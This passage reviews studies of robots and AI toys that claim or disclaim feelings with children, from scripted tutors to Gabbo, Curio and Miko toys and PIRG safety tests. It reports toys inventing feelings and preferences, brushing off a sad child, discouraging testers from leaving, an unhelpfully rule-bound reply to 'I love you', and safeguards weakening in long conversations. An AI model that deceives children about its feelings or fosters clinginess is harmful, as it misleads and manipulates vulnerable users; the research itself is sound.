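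Children felt about as close to the robot that confided in them as to the one that gave plain facts (3.50 against 3.54 out of 5), and trusted it about as much (3.98 against 3.97). If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on closeness runs from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 0.14, so a large benefit is unlikely. Children thought the confiding robot understood their feelings slightly less well (3.25 against 3.45). Van Straten and colleagues suggest that it told them too much too soon and failed to detect their discomfort.

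Some children also doubted that Nao usually kept these things to itself, which was the least honest claim in the script. They pointed out that many other children were taking part, or that a robot can't decide what to tell people.

But the experiment was a weak test of reciprocity, because no child told the robot anything private. The conversation lasted three or four minutes, Nao stood completely still, and relatives could stay in the room.

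Nao also asked roughly half of the children questions in return, such as what sport they liked to play. This raised trust from 3.85 to 4.09, even though Nao's replies to their answers were deliberately neutral. A designer can therefore gain some trust without inventing anything. However, these children also believed more strongly that Nao understood their thoughts, and a later analysis suggested that this belief accounted for part of the extra trust. Nao was following a script and understood nothing, so even simple questions can mislead children about what a robot understands.

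*Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) reports a study of 86 younger children, aged 3 to 8, with an average age of 5.3. An adult told some of the children that Tega, the fluffy storytelling robot, had ears hidden under its fur that sometimes didn't work very well. Tega later told these children that it needed help and practice to hear better. With some children, Tega also matched its speaking rate, pitch and volume to theirs, which researchers call entrainment.

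Children who heard the backstory were more likely to accept the robot's poor hearing. Those who got both the backstory and the matched speech used more of the new vocabulary when they retold Tega's story. They were also more likely to see Tega as humanlike and to do something it asked.

The backstory was largely true of social robots in general, which often fail to recognise speech, but less true of this Tega, because a person operated it from a laptop in the same room and could presumably hear the child. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal acknowledge that describing the robot as interested in stories was deceptive, since robots don't have interests. Tega also told every child its favourite colour, so the experiment had no group without invented preferences and can't show what inventing them adds. The results do suggest that a mostly true story about a robot's limits can help 5-year-olds learn if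 the robot also responds to how they speak.

### The Chicago tutors

Wright and colleagues made the more direct comparison in social-emotional learning, a school subject that teaches children to manage their emotions and get on with other people. A robot's feelings might seem especially useful there. They recruited 52 pupils aged 9 and 10 at three Chicago schools. All had already studied a four-step method for settling disagreements: say the problem, think of solutions, explore the outcomes, and pick a solution.

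The researchers assigned the pupils at random to three groups. Seventeen had four private lessons over two weeks with a fictional robot, 18 had the same lessons with a factual robot, and 17 had no robot lessons. All three groups continued with their normal classes.

Both robots were Misty IIs. The fictional robot presented each practice problem as something that had happened to it. It also expressed emotions and preferences, and said that it enjoyed "spending time with my robot friends". The factual robot told the same stories about other people and acknowledged having no friends or life outside the study. It said "I don't feel emotions myself" and that it had learned a lot about them from the internet, books and people's conversations.

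A language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, composed the replies within a fixed lesson plan. In this way the tutors were more like AI toys than like Nao, which spoke prepared sentences. Some pupils tried to distract the robot from the lesson, but it steered them back. But the lessons were short and closely planned, and a researcher was always within earshot.

After the last lesson, the pupils rated how much feeling the robot had, from 0 for none to 3 for a lot. The fictional robot averaged 1.12 and the factual robot 0.17. Both robots used the same expressive voice and movements, so at this age a robot's words can apparently affect children's judgments more than its tone does. Even after four lessons of emotional talk, the fictional robot's average was only slightly above "a little", which suggests that many of these pupils didn't fully believe what it said.

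The pupils' answers about friends were less clear. Fourteen of the 17 pupils with the fictional robot said it had friends. Of the 18 with the factual robot, 15 said "maybe", although it had told them it had none. Perhaps some of them considered themselves its friends.

### How much the pupils learned

The pupils took a nine-point test on the four-step method before and after the two weeks. Three who had learned with a robot missed the second test.

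| | Fictional robot | Factual robot | No robot lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with both tests | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Average score before | 5.67 | 4.65 | 4.76 |
| Average score after | 7.20 | 6.88 | 5.24 |
| Average normalised gain | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.21 |

Normalised gain is the share of the available improvement that a pupil achieves:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (9 − score before)

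A pupil who goes from 5 to 7, when she could have gained four points, has a normalised gain of 0.5. The measure is useful here because the pupils with the factual robot started about a point lower than those with the fictional robot, so they had more room to improve.

The group without robot lessons has a negative average normalised gain, although its average score rose by about half a point. This can happen because the formula gives a lot of weight to a fall from a high score. For example, if one pupil goes from 3 to 6 and another from 8 to 6, their average score rises from 5.5 to 6. But the first has a normalised gain of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 and the second has −2 ÷ 1 = −2, so their average gain is −0.75. The highest possible gain is 1, while a pupil who falls from 8 to 0 has a gain of −8.

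A few pupils who started well and then did badly could therefore have pulled the third group's average below zero. Its gains varied much more than those of the other two groups, with a standard deviation of 1.07 compared with 0.44 and 0.39. Applying the formula to each group's average scores, instead of to each pupil's, gives gains of 0.46 for the fictional robot, 0.51 for the factual robot and 0.11 for no robot. The groups with robots still gained more, but the difference is smaller than in the published results.

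Wright and colleagues found that pupils with either robot gained significantly more than those without one. This is evidence that four extra private lessons help, but it doesn't show that a robot needs to give them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the robots with a human tutor or a tablet.

### Whether the two robots taught equally well

The gains of the two robot groups did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, that is only weak evidence that the gains were equal. Wright and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would consider important, and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The stated margin was a Cohen's d of 0.5, or half a standard deviation, and the researchers concluded that the two robots had produced equivalent gains.

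The published figures don't seem to match that margin. The following recalculation is not in the paper and uses only the paper's averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

1. The factual robot's advantage in normalised gain is 0.562 − 0.421 = 0.141.
2. The standard error of that difference, a measure of its uncertainty, is √(0.444²/15 + 0.389²/17) ≈ 0.1485.
3. The standard deviation of the two groups combined is about 0.416, so a margin of half a standard deviation is 0.208 in normalised gain.
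4. With that margin, the test statistic is (0.141 − 0.208) ÷ 0.1485 ≈ −0.45, with a p-value of about 0.33. That is far from the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test fails.
5. With a margin of 0.5 in normalised gain itself, the statistic is (0.141 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1485 ≈ −2.42, which is exactly the published value.

The researchers therefore appear to have used a margin of 0.5 in raw gain, which is about 1.2 standard deviations. That margin is very generous, since the robots could have counted as equivalent even if one taught much better than the other. Statistical software often accepts a margin in either raw units or standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have mixed up the two. They may also have chosen the margin deliberately. The paper refers readers to a supplement for its approach to the test.

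The stricter test could not have succeeded with so few pupils. The 90 percent confidence interval extends about 0.25 on either side of the measured difference, which is more than the margin of 0.208, so even identical averages would have failed the test. If the two robots really taught equally well, researchers would need about 70 pupils with each to have an 80 percent chance of showing this within that margin.

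The data are more informative about whether honesty harms learning. The confidence interval runs from −0.111 to 0.394, so the factual robot could plausibly have been worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation or better by almost a whole one. A loss of half a standard deviation is unlikely (one-sided p ≈ 0.013). The equivalence test fails only because the factual robot may have been considerably better.

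*To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend*, the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, describes factual robots as able to perform "as well or better". That is a fairer summary of the test scores than "equivalent", although 32 pupils are too few to establish it firmly. The study won the Best Paper Award at a leading conference on human-robot interaction in 2026, so other designers will probably cite it.

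### What pupils said in the lessons

Wright and colleagues also examined how pupils talked during the lessons. Gemini scored the transcripts, giving points whenever a pupil showed that she understood or was using one of the lesson's concepts. The researchers divided each pupil's points by the number of times she spoke. The groups scored about the same in the first two lessons. In the third, pupils with the factual robot averaged 0.72 points per utterance, against 0.49 with the fictional robot, and in the fourth they averaged 0.79 against 0.47. Both of these differences were statistically significant.

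One explanation the researchers offer is that the factual robot taught the material better. Pupils may have felt less anxious with a less humanlike tutor, or the fictional robot's emotions may have distracted them. Wright and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a robot tutor's social behaviour sometimes reduced what children learned.

Another possible explanation is that both groups learned the same amount, but the pupils with the fictional robot were being polite. The third and fourth lessons are about judging solutions and choosing one. If the robot says it quarrelled with a friend and asks whether its plan was any good, a kind child may avoid using the lesson's formal terms to call the plan bad, though she wouldn't worry about criticising a stranger's plan in a story.

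If the two groups had done equally well on the written test, that would favour politeness as the explanation, because pupils don't have to consider anyone's feelings on paper. But the test results are compatible with a substantial advantage for the factual robot, so better teaching is still a possible explanation. Politeness explains well why the gap opened in the lessons about evaluating solutions, but a robot that distracts pupils could also harm their learning gradually.

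The scoring adds some uncertainty. Three researchers graded a sample of 15 transcripts, and their grades agreed well with Gemini's. But anyone reading the robot's lines can tell which robot it is, which might influence a grader. Dividing by the number of utterances also lowers the score of a pupil who adds friendly remarks such as "Me too!" but uses the concepts just as much.

Unlike the other robot, the fictional one told stories about itself, had friends and expressed emotions, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Researchers could test the politeness explanation by having a robot that claims feelings tell stories about other people. If pupils then used the lesson's terms freely, the personal stories would have been the obstacle, but if they still held back, the claimed feelings would be the likelier cause.

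Either interpretation gives designers a reason not to use a robot tutor with invented feelings in this subject. A pupil who knows how to judge a solution but won't do so aloud gets less practice and gives the robot less information about what she still needs to learn.

### Closeness to the Chicago tutors

Wright and colleagues expected the fictional robot to score higher on closeness, enjoyment and self-disclosure, but they detected no difference on any of them. At the end of each lesson, the robot invited the pupil to share an experience of her own. Pupils' answers to the two robots did not differ noticeably in the number of words or details, even though encouraging people to share more is a main reason for giving robots invented anecdotes.

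The evidence on closeness is limited. The researchers asked only whether pupils thought of the robot as a fellow student, a teacher or something in between. Of the 35 pupils, 17 chose a teacher and 10 chose something in between. A pupil can be very fond of a teacher, so the answers are a poor measure of affection.

The group was also small. An experiment with 35 pupils has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in a measure such as the number of words only if the difference is nearly a whole standard deviation. The Amsterdam experiments dealt with losses of closeness about a quarter of that size. The Chicago result is compatible with a loss that small or no loss at all.

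Wright and colleagues had planned for 111 pupils, but one school dropped out and they recruited the rest through teachers' emails to parents. They calculated afterwards that 52 pupils gave enough statistical power. That calculation used the difference in test gains among all three groups, which came mostly from the group without a robot, so it doesn't show that the study could detect a difference between the two robots in pupils' closeness to them.

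### A frightened robot that asks for help

*Can You Help Me* tested a robot's emotional language separately from what the robot did about a problem. Each child played a tablet game with a Misty II robot, looking for hidden gold. Four times, the robot seemed to lose its camera connection or not to know which square to choose. It reported the problem neutrally to some children and told others that it felt scared or stressed, changing its voice and eyes to match. It then either asked the child for help or said that it would take a guess.

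The table shows average closeness on a scale from 0 to 3.

| | Asked for help | Did not ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| Neutral wording | 2.32 | 2.40 |

Emotional wording on its own did not make children feel closer to the robot. Closeness averaged 2.31 for the two emotional robots and 2.36 for the two neutral ones. Children felt least close to the robot that announced its fear and then carried on without them. The researchers compare it to a person who constantly complains but never asks for support.

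Children felt closest to the frightened robot that asked for help, but not significantly closer than to the neutral robot that asked for help. The strongest argument for invented fear is that it made children more eager to play again (2.60 out of 3, against 2.04 for the neutral robot that asked for help). A toy company would value that effect, but it would also be a reason to worry about toys that play on a child's sympathy. Each group had about 25 children, so all these comparisons are rough.

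About half the children who met the frightened, help-seeking robot gave it some emotional help, such as telling it to take a deep breath, compared with a quarter of those whose help-seeking robot expressed no emotion. But children's answers to the interviewer's general questions about the robot's emotional capacities did not vary with the version they had met. A child may comfort a robot during a game without concluding that it has feelings, which fits the view that children are partly playing along.

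Asking for help also raised trust (2.72 against 2.43), whether or not the robot sounded upset. A robot tutor can say "My camera isn't working, so can you tell me which squares are left?", and the statement is honest if the camera really has failed. In this experiment the faults were staged, so even the neutral robot's requests involved pretence.

### A warm chatbot and a dry one

The largest difference in closeness comes from a study that didn't use a robot. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two written conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student's classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. The transparent one said that AI doesn't experience feelings and offered similar advice in an informational tone.

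On a scale from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the transparent one 2.83. They also trusted the relational chatbot more (3.95 against 3.64). Among those who chose one of the chatbots or said that both seemed equally good, 67 percent preferred the relational chatbot and 14 percent the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children also favored the relational chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53 percent against 29 percent).

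The participants only read someone else's conversation and rated closeness on a single question, from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close". An adolescent could choose a high number because the chatbot sounded affectionate, without feeling any affection for it herself.

The two chatbots differed in tone as well as honesty. The transparent one mentioned its lack of feelings only once. Otherwise it cited research and talked about what many students experience, while the other told the student that her ideas mattered. A third chatbot could have been both warm and honest: "That sounds like a horrible afternoon. I'm a computer program, so I can't be upset for you, but I'd like to hear what your ideas were." Even this reply contains a small fiction, "I'd like". Without a third chatbot like this for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost closeness came from the disclaimer and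 how much from the dry tone.

Kim and colleagues report that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful. The relational chatbot averaged 4.29 and the transparent one 3.88, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for other characteristics. But this 0.41-point gap is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. Judging by the published standard deviations, a simple comparison of each adolescent's two ratings would have found the difference in helpfulness significant as well. The adolescents probably did find the transparent chatbot less helpful.

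The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents described poorer family relationships. These associations don't show that loneliness or anxiety causes the preference, but they suggest that the young people who most like to hear a machine say that it cares may be those with the most reason to rely on it.

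### When candour costs closeness, and when it might cost learning

A robot's honesty about having no feelings seems most likely to reduce closeness when the robot mainly offers conversation. The transparent chatbot offered the student only its replies, so if those were cool, the student had little else to like. The Chicago tutor also taught a lesson, played a warm-up game, and remembered what each pupil had told it, and most of its pupils may have liked it for those things. But the difference between the studies could also be due to their size, and the 2023 Amsterdam experiment found that closeness fell when the robot itself gave the explanation.

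The effect of removing a robot's invented feelings also depends on what the designer puts in their place. A robot that is honest about itself can still ask a child questions, remember her answers and ask for her help when it needs it. The experiments link questions and requests for help to greater trust, whether or not the robot talks about emotion. A hospital robot that stops telling its sad stories but keeps asking a child about her football team might lose very little of her trust.

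None of these experiments found that children learned less from a robot that was honest about having no feelings. In the Chicago study, honesty is unlikely to have greatly reduced learning among the pupils, who were 9 and 10 and were learning to solve everyday quarrels. A loss is more plausible over a school year, when a child might lose interest in an honest robot and skip lessons. The Chicago study was too short to test this, because its pupils had only four lessons, while the robot was still new to them.

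Preschoolers may find a story about a stranger harder to follow than one the robot tells about itself. Nobody has tested this at that age by comparing honest robots with robots that have invented feelings. Designers can still borrow from picture books, since most of those for 4-year-olds are about someone other than the reader or the person reading aloud. A robot can tell a child about a rabbit who quarrelled with her best friend, and give the rabbit a trembling voice, without claiming to be the rabbit.

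## Observations of children with talking toys and home robots

Unlike Nao and the Chicago tutors, AI toys at home don't follow a script or lesson plan. Researchers have recorded children as young as 3 playing with such toys. The published exchanges contain few direct statements about feelings, true or false. Much of the trouble came from replies that no designer would have written, and the children had to decide for themselves what they were talking to.

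### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, Spichak (2026) reports that a University of Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies of AI toys and children up to age 5. All seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, before language models were common in toys. The team's leaders, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, therefore made their own recordings for *AI in the Early Years*, published in March 2026.

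The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. The children were 3 to 5 years old and were filmed in spring 2025, according to a WIRED story reposted by traeai. They played for 6 to 15 minutes, according to AcademicJobs, a careers website. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

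Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may only reflect vivid imaginations. The same doubt applies to the children who hugged Robovie, though it is greater for 3-year-olds than for 9-year-olds. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's preprint on the play sessions, also reports that children were curious about what the toy could perceive. This curiosity is slightly better evidence that they were thinking about its mind, though it could also have been part of a game.

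The researchers also surveyed early-years practitioners, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. According to the university, 69 percent of those surveyed said the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety. AcademicJobs reports that 39 practitioners were surveyed, which fits these figures (27 of 39 and 19 of 39).

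*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the preprint on this part of the project, reports that participants could imagine the toys helping with language and communication but thought friendship was the wrong role for them. One practitioner was uneasy about a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". These informed opinions explain why the adults cared about Gabbo's answers, but they aren't evidence of what the children believed.

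### The answer to "I love you"

When one five-year-old said "I love you" to Gabbo, the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" and asked how the child would like to proceed. The reply did not claim love or mention the toy's feelings, but it handled the child's feelings less well. Adults usually remind a five-year-old of the rules when she has broken one, so a child who understood only the tone could conclude that it was wrong to express affection. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* relays the Cambridge report's criticisms that the language was not child-friendly and that the toy never explained why the topic was off limits.

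Gibson thinks the guardrail may go too far. She does not want the toy to affirm love. She suggests that it could call the remark sweet, say that it is "just a toy and a bot" and doesn't have "feelings like you do", and tell the child she can give it a hug. She says somebody would have to test this with families first.

Her version is much kinder and more informative. The child learns what Gabbo is, that she has done nothing wrong, and what she can do next. However, "like you do" has the same drawback as "like yours". The hug is harder to judge. It invites more of the affection that worried the practitioners, but children also hug soft toys that don't talk, and refusing a hug would be an odd way to teach honesty.

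### The answer to "I'm sad"

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, argues against AI toys and gives the longest account of the other well-known exchange. A three-year-old, called Joshua in the piece, asked Gabbo several times, "Are you sad?" Gabbo eventually answered that it was feeling great and asked what was on his mind. Joshua said, "I'm sad." Gabbo replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going."

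Common Dreams treats this as a toy shutting down a boy who was trying to talk about sadness, but leaves out that Gabbo had misheard him. According to Dezeen, the toy took "I'm sad" for "you're sad", and its reply makes sense as an answer to that. Knowing about the mistake could help an engineer improve the speech recognition, but it would have made no difference to Joshua, who had said he was sad and heard that the toy was happy.

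Gabbo would not tell one child it loved her, but it claimed a feeling twice within a few lines to another, saying that it was feeling great and was a happy bot. Both claims are what Danaher calls superficial state deception. Any restrictions Curio had put on declarations of love evidently did not cover cheerfulness, perhaps because a cheerful toy sounds harmless. It isn't quite harmless with a sad child, because the toy's claimed good mood becomes the reason to change the subject. According to the University of Cambridge account, the reply may have signalled to the boy that his sadness was unimportant. Goodacre's larger worry is that a child may take a feeling to the toy instead of to an adult, and then get comfort from neither.

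An honest answer alone would have helped Joshua only a little. If Gabbo had answered his first question with "No, I'm a toy, so I can't be sad," Joshua would have had a true answer but might still have been left alone with whatever prompted him to ask. Common Dreams interprets his questions as a way of approaching his own sadness by first attributing it to the toy. That is plausible, though a three-year-old may also ask a toy whether it is sad because he wants to know. Either way, a small child's repeated questions about sadness are a good reason for the toy to ask how the child is feeling.

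A better reply might be: "I'm a toy, so I don't get sad. Are you sad? Let's tell a grown-up." Nobody has tested this line, but because it asks about the child's feelings, it works whether the software registers "I'm sad" or "you're sad". Makers should expect such mix-ups with three-year-olds, whose speech is often unclear.

### True answers in the middle of a game

Another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. Gabbo said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. Like its earlier remark that it did not sleep, this reply was accurate and ended a game the child had started.

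Gabbo had answered a move in a game as if it were a factual question. A toy should answer "Do you sleep?" truthfully, but a child who says "Time to go to sleep" while tucking it in is pretending. A toy can often play along without saying anything false about itself. If Gabbo had responded to the present by asking "What's inside?", the child would have made up the rest, and the toy would not have claimed to be delighted. Designers can therefore make a toy honest about feelings without having it correct every fiction. However, software that confuses a parent's voice with a child's, as Gabbo's did, will probably also have trouble telling pretence from a sincere question.

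Reading the toy's packaging would not have revealed these failures. Observation can uncover them and record what a child said just before and after, but it is poor at showing how common they are. If a failure affected one child in five, a study of 14 children would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing it (0.8 to the 14th power). If it affected one child in 20, the chance of missing it would be roughly even. An exchange that occurred with one child out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 percent to about a third of all children.

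The Cambridge sessions can't establish cause and effect either. Several children became visibly frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening, but there was no second toy for comparison, so the sessions don't show how much better a more attentive one would have done. They also don't show whether the reply about guidelines changed how the five-year-old felt about Gabbo a week later. The preprint on the play sessions calls for studies that follow children over time.

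### Eight children who tested the toys

Older children have more ways of finding out what a toy is. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington in October 2025. Small groups played freely with Gabbo or one of two other Curio toys, Grem and the plush rocket Grok. The researchers analysed about 262 minutes of video, the toys' conversation logs, and comics in which the children drew what might happen next with a toy.

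The children belonged to KidsTeam UW, a standing group that helps adults design technology, so they were used to criticising gadgets in front of researchers. Three of them used AI every day. Children without that practice might well be more polite to a toy or slower to find its limits.

The children began by asking the toy's name, birthday and favourite things, much as they would with a new classmate. The toys gave invented answers. Grok, for example, said its birthday was August 28. When a toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed, and one of them, Ivy (all names are pseudonyms), hugged it. The toys also called one another friends, and after Grok mentioned celebrating with them, a boy called Joon asked when the friends' birthdays were. That answer would have to be invented too, and a toy with a made-up life will need more such answers for as long as the child stays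 curious.

The toys also truthfully admitted some limits. Grem said that it couldn't draw, and Logan wrote on a sticky note, "He cannot draw," and that he wished it could. Ivy was surprised to hear that Grem couldn't swim. The children were sometimes disappointed by a limit, as when Elias tickled the toys' toes and they didn't laugh, but they took it as information and kept playing. This is encouraging for a designer who wants a toy to be frank, but Grem softened its admission about swimming by saying it would love to swim at a beach if it could, and it is easier to hear that a toy can't draw than that it can't care about you.

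The published account includes no interview question about whether the toys had feelings, so the children's ideas about the toys' minds have to be inferred from what they did. The children set harder and harder sums, and Joon cheered when the toy finally failed to solve one. Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Aayushi Dangol says the children found the mixture of a plush body and signs of intelligence both interesting and disturbing.

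The children also tried teasing. Elias told a toy that he was smarter than it was, and the toy agreed that he was really smart. When the children asked if it had chocolate on its face, it answered, "my favorite candy is you". Dangol and colleagues conclude that the children took this as a sign that a toy could know facts and still miss what people meant.

Logan tested a toy he had decided was evil by asking it whether it was. It said no, it was fun. "Is that what an evil person would say?" he asked, and the toy replied, "You got me there." He had noticed that a speaker's report about itself can't settle a question about its character, because a bad speaker would say the same thing. Few four-year-olds are likely to raise this objection, but a child who reasons like Logan could treat "I have no feelings" the same way and would need some evidence besides what the toy says.

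### Insults without consequences

The children turned against the toys mostly because the toys didn't listen. The adults had told them that "go to sleep" would end a conversation. Elias tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but the toy kept offering things to do. He said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

The children called the toys ugly, dumb and fake. Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean, and Joon repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy once misheard as "killing rocks". The toys stayed friendly throughout and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues think the children learned from this that cruelty had no consequences, and went further because they met no resistance.

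That may be right, but frustration also explains much of it. Joon drew Grok in water as a punishment because it "did not work" and "did not listen", and people also swear at printers, which don't apologise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a toy that listened well and still accepted every insult.

Dangol and colleagues ask whether AI toys could set boundaries, show resistance or signal discomfort, so that children get the social feedback they would get from a playmate. Of the study's suggestions, this is the hardest to reconcile with honesty, because a toy has no discomfort to signal. Robovie's complaint of hurt feelings suggests that such a signal can be persuasive. A toy that says "That hurts my feelings" might improve a child's manners by teaching her the false belief that it has feelings.

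A toy doesn't have to claim hurt feelings to set a boundary, just as a teacher can stop a child from shouting at a puppet without saying that the puppet is upset. The toy could say, "I don't play games with name-calling. Do you want a joke or a story?" and then stop responding to the insults. This could still go wrong, because the toy would have to tell an insult from a joke, which the Curio toys could not do.

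The comics show how the children responded to a toy that behaved badly. In one scenario, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then putting it in the trash. Ivy wanted an apology, and imagined leaving the toy alone in the playroom and never telling it a secret again. In another scenario, the toy forgets a child's friends and asks for a subscription to extend its memory. Sofia haggled with it over the $4.99 a month. Ivy and Sofia both treated the toy as something that could have acted differently, although a company had set the price and decided what the toy would store. The researchers had written the misbehaviour into each scenario, so the drawings show how children judge a breach of trust but not whether they expect one.

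### Toys that children designed

A child who writes a toy's character has a good chance to see that it is made up. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, gave 76 children aged 7 to 9 that chance at a summer programme in five elementary schools in the southeastern United States. Over two weeks, each child chose a familiar toy, photographed it, and answered questions such as what its job was and how it should behave. A language model then spoke as that toy on a school computer, while the toy itself stayed silent.

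The researchers could identify the toy in 71 cases, and nearly half of these toys were stuffed animals. The table shows what the children wanted from the toys. A toy could have several personality traits or rules, so only the main-role categories are mutually exclusive.

| What the child specified | Share of 71 designs |
|---|---|
| Main role: helping or looking after people | 41% |
| Main role: company and emotional support | 23% |
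| Main role: play, entertainment or adventure | 23% |
| Personality: warm (kind, friendly, caring) | 68% |
| Personality: playful or funny | 41% |
| Rule: be polite and respectful | 58% |
| Rule: don't hurt anyone | 38% |

The children wanted kind toys with good manners and rarely asked for intelligent ones. They wanted a helper more often than a companion. The worksheets included word banks for describing their toys, which may have made words such as "kind" more common than they would have been on a blank page. Some children also wrote that their toy should tell the truth, but nobody seems to have asked them how that rule would apply when someone asks a caring toy whether it really cares.

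Xiao and colleagues then examined what the children typed or said to their creations. They counted 1,541 of the 2,539 messages as probes, meaning attempts to find something out about the toy. A third of the probes were about who the toy was. Those and questions about what it knew and could do made up 87 percent of the probes. The other 13 percent, about 200 messages, tested the toy's memory or its relationship with the child.

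Given that small share, if the toy told the truth about its feelings only when a child asked, most questions would not have triggered the answer. The children were in a classroom, where teachers supplied some of the test questions and at one stage deliberately introduced factual errors for the children to catch. A child alone with the same toy at bedtime might ask about love far more often, but we can't tell from the classroom logs.

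When a toy strayed from the character they had given it, most children corrected it in conversation and tried again. Few changed the settings, although they had written them themselves and had been taught that the software works by predicting the next word. They may have seen the toy as someone to talk to rather than a program to edit, or typing another message may have been less work than reopening a form. In the earlier experiment that van Straten and colleagues describe, children who watched someone program a robot still credited it with feelings. Designing a toy's character may not prevent this either, but Xiao and colleagues worked from worksheets and chat logs, which record what children asked a toy and not what they believed about it.

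### Robots that stay, and a robot that stopped

None of these children took a toy home, and a short session can't show what a robot may become to a family over years. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to families who had taken home Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud, about four years earlier. Most had kept it, even though the children had largely outgrown its books, and for some it had become a keepsake. Families keep outgrown teddy bears too, so keeping a robot doesn't show that anyone still thinks it has feelings. Families who were fond of their robot were probably also more willing to talk to researchers again.

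Moxie, a companion robot that cost about $800 and was made for children aged roughly 5 to 10, could not retire gradually as Luka could, because it relied on its maker's online service to hold conversations. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, told owners that a funding round had fallen through and that the robots would stop working. The company supplied a letter to help parents explain this to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying at the news, and others were angry at losing an expensive product without a refund. Embodied later released software that let technically capable owners run the robot from their own computer.

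The videos show that some children grieved, but they are poor evidence of how many did, because parents whose children didn't mind had little reason to post. It is also unclear from the videos why the children were crying. A child may be sad about losing a companion or frightened for the robot, and only the fear depends on thinking that Moxie can suffer. A parent can truthfully say that Moxie won't be scared or in pain when it stops, which may comfort a child who is worried about the robot but won't help one who will miss talking to it. For the child who will miss it, a maker's obligations before closing a service matter more than what the robot once said about its feelings.

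## Safety tests of AI toys, and surveys of parents and other adults

Common Sense Media and PIRG test AI toys by having testers talk to them. A tester can tell a toy "I love you," rephrase it, and try again half an hour later, whereas researchers who film children at play have to wait for a child to say it. Several of the clearest recorded examples of toys claiming to have feelings come from these tests. Common Sense Media has also paid for polls of parents, and most of the parents polled don't want a toy to be their child's friend.

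### How a product test works

In a safety test, an adult sets up the toy as if for a child and then talks to it. For its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media tested Curio's plush alien Grem, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu and the robot Miko 3, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. The testers asked prepared questions on sensitive subjects and also chatted freely. They rated the replies against the organisation's own standards for what suits a child of a given age.

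They judged 27 percent of the replies unsuitable, but a parent can learn little from this figure about whether a toy claims to have feelings. The unsuitable replies included material about drugs, self-harm, risky stunts and "inappropriate boundaries". That last category may cover declarations of love, but the assessment gives no separate count of them. It also doesn't give the total number of replies. WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media* reports that the organisation published no ratings for individual toys, so most of the unsuitable replies could have come from one toy.

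The testers also chose the topics. A tester who keeps bringing up drugs and dangerous jumps will get more bad replies than a child who mostly wants jokes, so 27 percent is not an estimate of how often children get bad replies at home.

The youngest account had a stated age of 6, although the assessment covers toys designed for children as young as 3. Common Sense Media's strictest advice, that children 5 and under should not have AI toys, is therefore based on what is known about early development and on how the toys answered accounts with older stated ages. The toys might speak more simply or more carefully to a 4-year-old, or they might answer the same way.

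PIRG's testers hold some long conversations with the toys. KERO reports that in the 2026 tests, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs AI Panda's after 30 to 40. The children whom the Cambridge researchers filmed with Gabbo played for 15 minutes at most, so this kind of fault would not have shown up.

PIRG's staff have given different accounts of how hard it is to get bad replies from AI toys. R.J. Cross told KERO that it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards of the two toys that became sexually explicit. Danny Katz, who directs PIRG's Colorado branch, told Denver7 that it "hasn't been that difficult" to make some toys say something inappropriate or become clingy. Both may be right, because a toy can take much longer to start talking about sex than to become clingy.

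### What the toys said about themselves

The four rounds of tests covered different toys, and only some of the findings concern how a toy presents itself to a child.

| Test | Toys | Findings about the toy's relationship with the child |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG, 2025 | Grok, Kumma, Miko 3, Robot MINI | Two of the four at times discouraged testers from leaving |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Grem, Bondu, Miko 3 | Declarations of affection and friendship, promises to be always available |
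| PIRG, 2026 | Seven, including Kumma, Miko 3, the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda | Miko 3 no longer clingy, though some other toys still were |
| Common Sense Media, November 2026 | Five internet-connected toys | Conduct that could undermine relationships with family and friends |

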